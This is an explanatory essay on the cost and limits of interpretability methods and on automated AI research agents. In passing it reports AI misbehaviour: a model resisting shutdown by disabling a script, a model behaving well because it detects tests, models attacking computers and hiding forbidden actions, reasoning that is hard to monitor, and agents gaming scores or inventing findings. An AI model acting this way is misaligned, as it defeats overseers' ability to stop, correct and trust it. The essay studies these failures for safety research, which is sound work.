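A sparse autoencoder has two weights for every combination of a feature and a number in the activation. One helps to measure the feature and the other helps to rebuild the activation. Suppose a model's activations contain 10,000 numbers. A dictionary of two million features, about the size OpenAI used on GPT-4o, then needs

$$2 \times 10{,}000 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 40 \text{ billion weights}$$

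Many complete language models are smaller than that, and this dictionary covers only one layer.

Next, someone has to label the features. Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the SPAR research programme, built an AI agent that guesses what a feature stands for, writes sentences to test the guess, and can steer the model to see what the feature does. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. At those prices, labelling the 16,000 features in their dictionary, which covers one layer of a two-billion-parameter model, would cost about $6,000 to $27,000. Labelling two million features would cost $780,000 to $3.4 million.

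The extra work did not improve the scores. On tests of how well a label predicts where its feature is active, the agent averaged 81.6%, while Delphi, a standard program that shows a language model some examples and asks for the pattern once, averaged 83.8%. But Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 of Delphi's labels by hand and found 19 inadequate. Seven of those were inadequate because the feature was mainly about predicting the next word and the label described only the text before it.

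A natural language autoencoder needs no labelling, but it is built from two copies of the model under study. A developer with a 100-billion-parameter model therefore has to train two more models of about that size to read a single layer. Reading is also slow. If each description is 150 tokens long, describing every token of a 1,000-token answer means generating 150,000 tokens.

Lenses are much smaller. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses gradients averaged over many positions in text to translate a layer's activations into words. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which mostly ignores groups of activations that give poor readouts. It still uses one linear map per layer. For activations of 10,000 numbers, that map has 100 million weights, 400 times fewer than the dictionary. The J++ lens picks up intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than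 the J-lens, but researchers still have to change something in the model to find out whether a step mattered to a particular failure.

Those changes require far more computation in models with more than 100 billion parameters. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. With 100 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, one run takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second on hardware that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. Ablating two million features one at a time would take a million seconds, nearly 12 days. Ablating as many in Pythia-70M would take 12 minutes by the same formula. Testing every pair of features in the large model, in case two of them can each cause the failure alone, would take about 32,000 years.

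Attribution cuts the search to under a minute. One forward and backward pass takes about as long as three ordinary runs, and ablating the 100 most suspicious features adds 50 seconds. However, investigators then depend on an estimate that can miss the real cause. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, also take less compute to run than dense models of the same total size.

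Diagnosis takes even more computation when a failure happens only some of the time. To detect reliably that an ablation has cut a failure rate from 10% to 5%, a researcher needs about 430 runs with the ablation and 430 without it. For a failure like Mythos 5's attacks, each run may be a long hacking task with a simulated internet.

### How much of a model anyone understands

Even with unlimited computing power, investigators can only test the possible causes that their methods identify. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and his colleagues announced that they had given up on complete reverse-engineering, meaning an account of everything a network computes. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists the obstacles that put this goal out of reach. One is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several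 unrelated concepts. SAEs are supposed to separate these concepts, but they fail to reproduce part of the activations, and this error shows no sign of going away. Another obstacle is that when researchers ablate one part of a network, later parts may compensate, which makes the result harder to interpret. A modern model's behaviour may also unfold over many turns, with random choices and calls to software tools, so explaining one pass through the network explains only a small part of that behaviour.

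In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire disputed the first of these obstacles in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had earlier helped find the evidence that persuaded many researchers of superposition, much of it from InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like two unrelated concepts sharing a neuron for lack of space. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

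He also retrained the network with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99% to 100% were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader categories, such as cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the small versions' neurons should have each represented several unrelated things.

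Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that start with one meaning and later respond to related ones too. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of examples might well call them unrelated.

His evidence for language models is more preliminary. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and he calls each direction a pole. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. He cautions that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one job.

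If he is right, investigators could skip the dictionary and study the neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons picked without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and steered models about as well as trained methods. At Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices, labelling all of Gemma 3 27B's roughly 1.3 million neurons would still cost between about $500,000 and $2.3 million, though that would cover the MLPs in every layer.

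According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' internal computation that anyone understands at below 0.01%. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

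Detailed measurements that Goodfire published three weeks later have weakened Potts's objection somewhat. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They ablated the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations on every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function or one that clearly dominated. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

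That last test is fairly easy, since even a judge with a rough description can tell a passage about Colorado from random text. In a stricter test, a language model predicted the neuron's activity word by word, and its predictions replaced the real values. When the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the ablation damage that the test allowed to be undone. The 2.9% is also an average over ordinary text, and a rare failure could depend on the weak activations that barely affect that average.

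A second objection is that larger models use more neurons on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needs about 20 times as many on each token.

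| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

inneratom-ai also point out that Tigges and colleagues left one group of neurons untouched, the shared expert that processes every token. Counting it, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% of the expert neurons alone. Outsiders also can't check whether the results carry over to the leading companies' closed models, as testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes, although that post expects at least some of them to.

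Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% probably measure different things. The 90% concerns what neurons do individually, and the 0.01% concerns what the whole network does with them. If 90% of neuron descriptions are right, errors are independent, and a failure runs through a chain of 20 neurons, the chance that all 20 descriptions are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A real failure may involve far more than 20 of the 286,000 neurons that a large Gemma model needs for one token.

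Neither percentage measures how often these methods explain a failure, which is what the developer wants to know. The closest figure so far is from the study of ordinary benchmark failures in small Qwen3 models, where attribution was informative for about 12% to 18% of the failures on three benchmarks. A similar count could settle much of the dispute over neurons. Researchers would collect failures in a large model, use the neuron descriptions to predict which ablations will stop each one, and report how often they were right. Hilton's figure would matter little in practice if the predictions were usually right. If they were wrong even though the individual descriptions were accurate, the result would support the critics who think the difficulty lies in combinations of neurons.

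### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's team responded to the obstacles by choosing more modest goals. It now starts from a practical problem, picks a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve looking inside the model. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction scores without knowing how better scores would be useful.

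Its main example is from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at detecting tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts. Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the field's ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless for this purpose. The method takes almost no compute, even on a very large model. It could also be a step in diagnosis, since it removes one explanation for a good test result.

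*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes an investigation that did not examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer and was warned that the computer would shut down before the work was finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Internal methods took a lot of resources to apply to a model of that size, so the team began by reading Gemini's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to prioritize the problems or the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

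This took little time or effort, and the result of editing the prompt is good evidence that the conflicting instructions caused the resistance. But it doesn't show what in the weights or the training made Gemini sometimes put the problems first. Rewording the prompt is only a workaround, like Coe's for the Pentium.

The practical approach has drawn two objections. A commenter on the post argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have said beforehand how their theories would be useful. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should work that way, but thinks too many already prefer to. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that looking inside models takes extra work, and that researchers who do it are then judged against methods that avoid it. The work that survives is the work that beats those methods, and it may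 not explain anything. This matters little to a developer who only wants to fix a fault, but it matters more for diagnosis, which aims to explain the fault.

Anthropic's team has made a similar move but draws a different conclusion about what to work on. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly at decomposing networks completely and now favours research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words.

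Lindsey gives two main reasons for working on diagnosis now. First, Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the company increasingly has to find out why and explain it to the public. The explanation often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Second, what models write is becoming a less reliable guide to their "thinking". Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

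The first reason shows demand for root-cause analysis, but not that the tools can supply it. In Anthropic's own study of Mythos 5's attacks, investigators learned more from editing the transcript and rerunning the model than from reading its activations. The second reason is stronger because it threatens the method that DeepMind's team used on Gemini. The researchers would have had to guess at Gemini's confusion if the model had not written it down.

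Whether internal methods are worth the effort therefore depends on a trend that researchers could measure. They could take failures with well-established causes from several generations of models and give two groups of investigators the same time to explain them, one with only the text and one with internal tools as well. On current evidence the tools would add little, since the AI auditors in AuditBench did best with prompting. If Lindsey is right about the trend, the advantage of having internal tools should grow with newer models.

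### Handing the work to AI agents

Searching for failures is much faster than having people investigate them. UK AISI published its analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour 12 weeks after noticing unusual data transfers. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after its own incidents, but studied only three models closely.

AI agents can already do the repair part of the work in bulk. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed training data and a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, checked the scores and tried again. At that rate, one processor could train 48 candidates a day. The best methods reduced all ten failures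 and largely preserved the model's general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer automated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents, and giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not help.

The agents don't need to know the cause of a failure. They automate the usual retraining and check the result more carefully than developers often do. This is probably the most serious competition for diagnosis, because few companies will spend three months tracing a fault if a developer can remove it in an afternoon and the repair holds on new tests. But the approach needs a benchmark for the failure, and nobody had one for Mythos 5's fake identities before the incident. It also has the same weakness as other retraining, since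 a model can behave well on every available test and still misbehave on prompts that resemble its bad training data.

Agents could produce diagnoses at a similar pace, but checking them is harder. A benchmark can score a repair automatically, but the true cause of a natural fault isn't known in advance, so there is no answer to check a diagnosis against. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) argues that the bottleneck has already moved from getting agents to run experiments to deciding whether to trust them. He considers the field well suited to agents because every experiment runs on a computer and researchers can test the findings by intervening on the model. His system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether an agent followed its own plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases.

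A poor scoring method can make the agents worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had tools for testing its hypotheses, but in one case it stopped investigating and reworded its label 45 times to gain two percentage points. It rarely used steering, because what it learned that way did not raise its score. Human experts with a full set of tools averaged 67.6%, well below both automated methods, partly because their labels were more accurate. For one feature, an expert wrote that it is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That label scored 59% on one of the tests, while Delphi's shorter label, the phrase "so far", scored 97.5%, because the language model doing the scoring had trouble applying a description with several conditions. Rosu and Wang had a similar problem when they rewarded auditors for alarming findings and the auditors made some up.

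Others are trying to automate the whole process. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) proposes a system in which a doctor, for example, could ask why a model gave certain advice, get an explanation in medical terms and order a specific correction. The paper is a research agenda with eight open questions and has no results yet. The research organisation Transluce is training specialised models to test other models and answer questions about their behaviour, according to Transluce's *Research*.

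The isolated-change test scales best, since an agent can name a cause and a separate program can ablate it and count the failures. But if an agent tries 100 features unrelated to a failure, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to reduce it by luck, about five will look like causes. An agent that reports only its best result will then almost always have a convincing but false diagnosis. To guard against this, the program would have to repeat the ablation on prompts the agent has never seen. That takes 430 runs with the ablation and 430 without for each suspect, which is practical for one suspect but not for two million.
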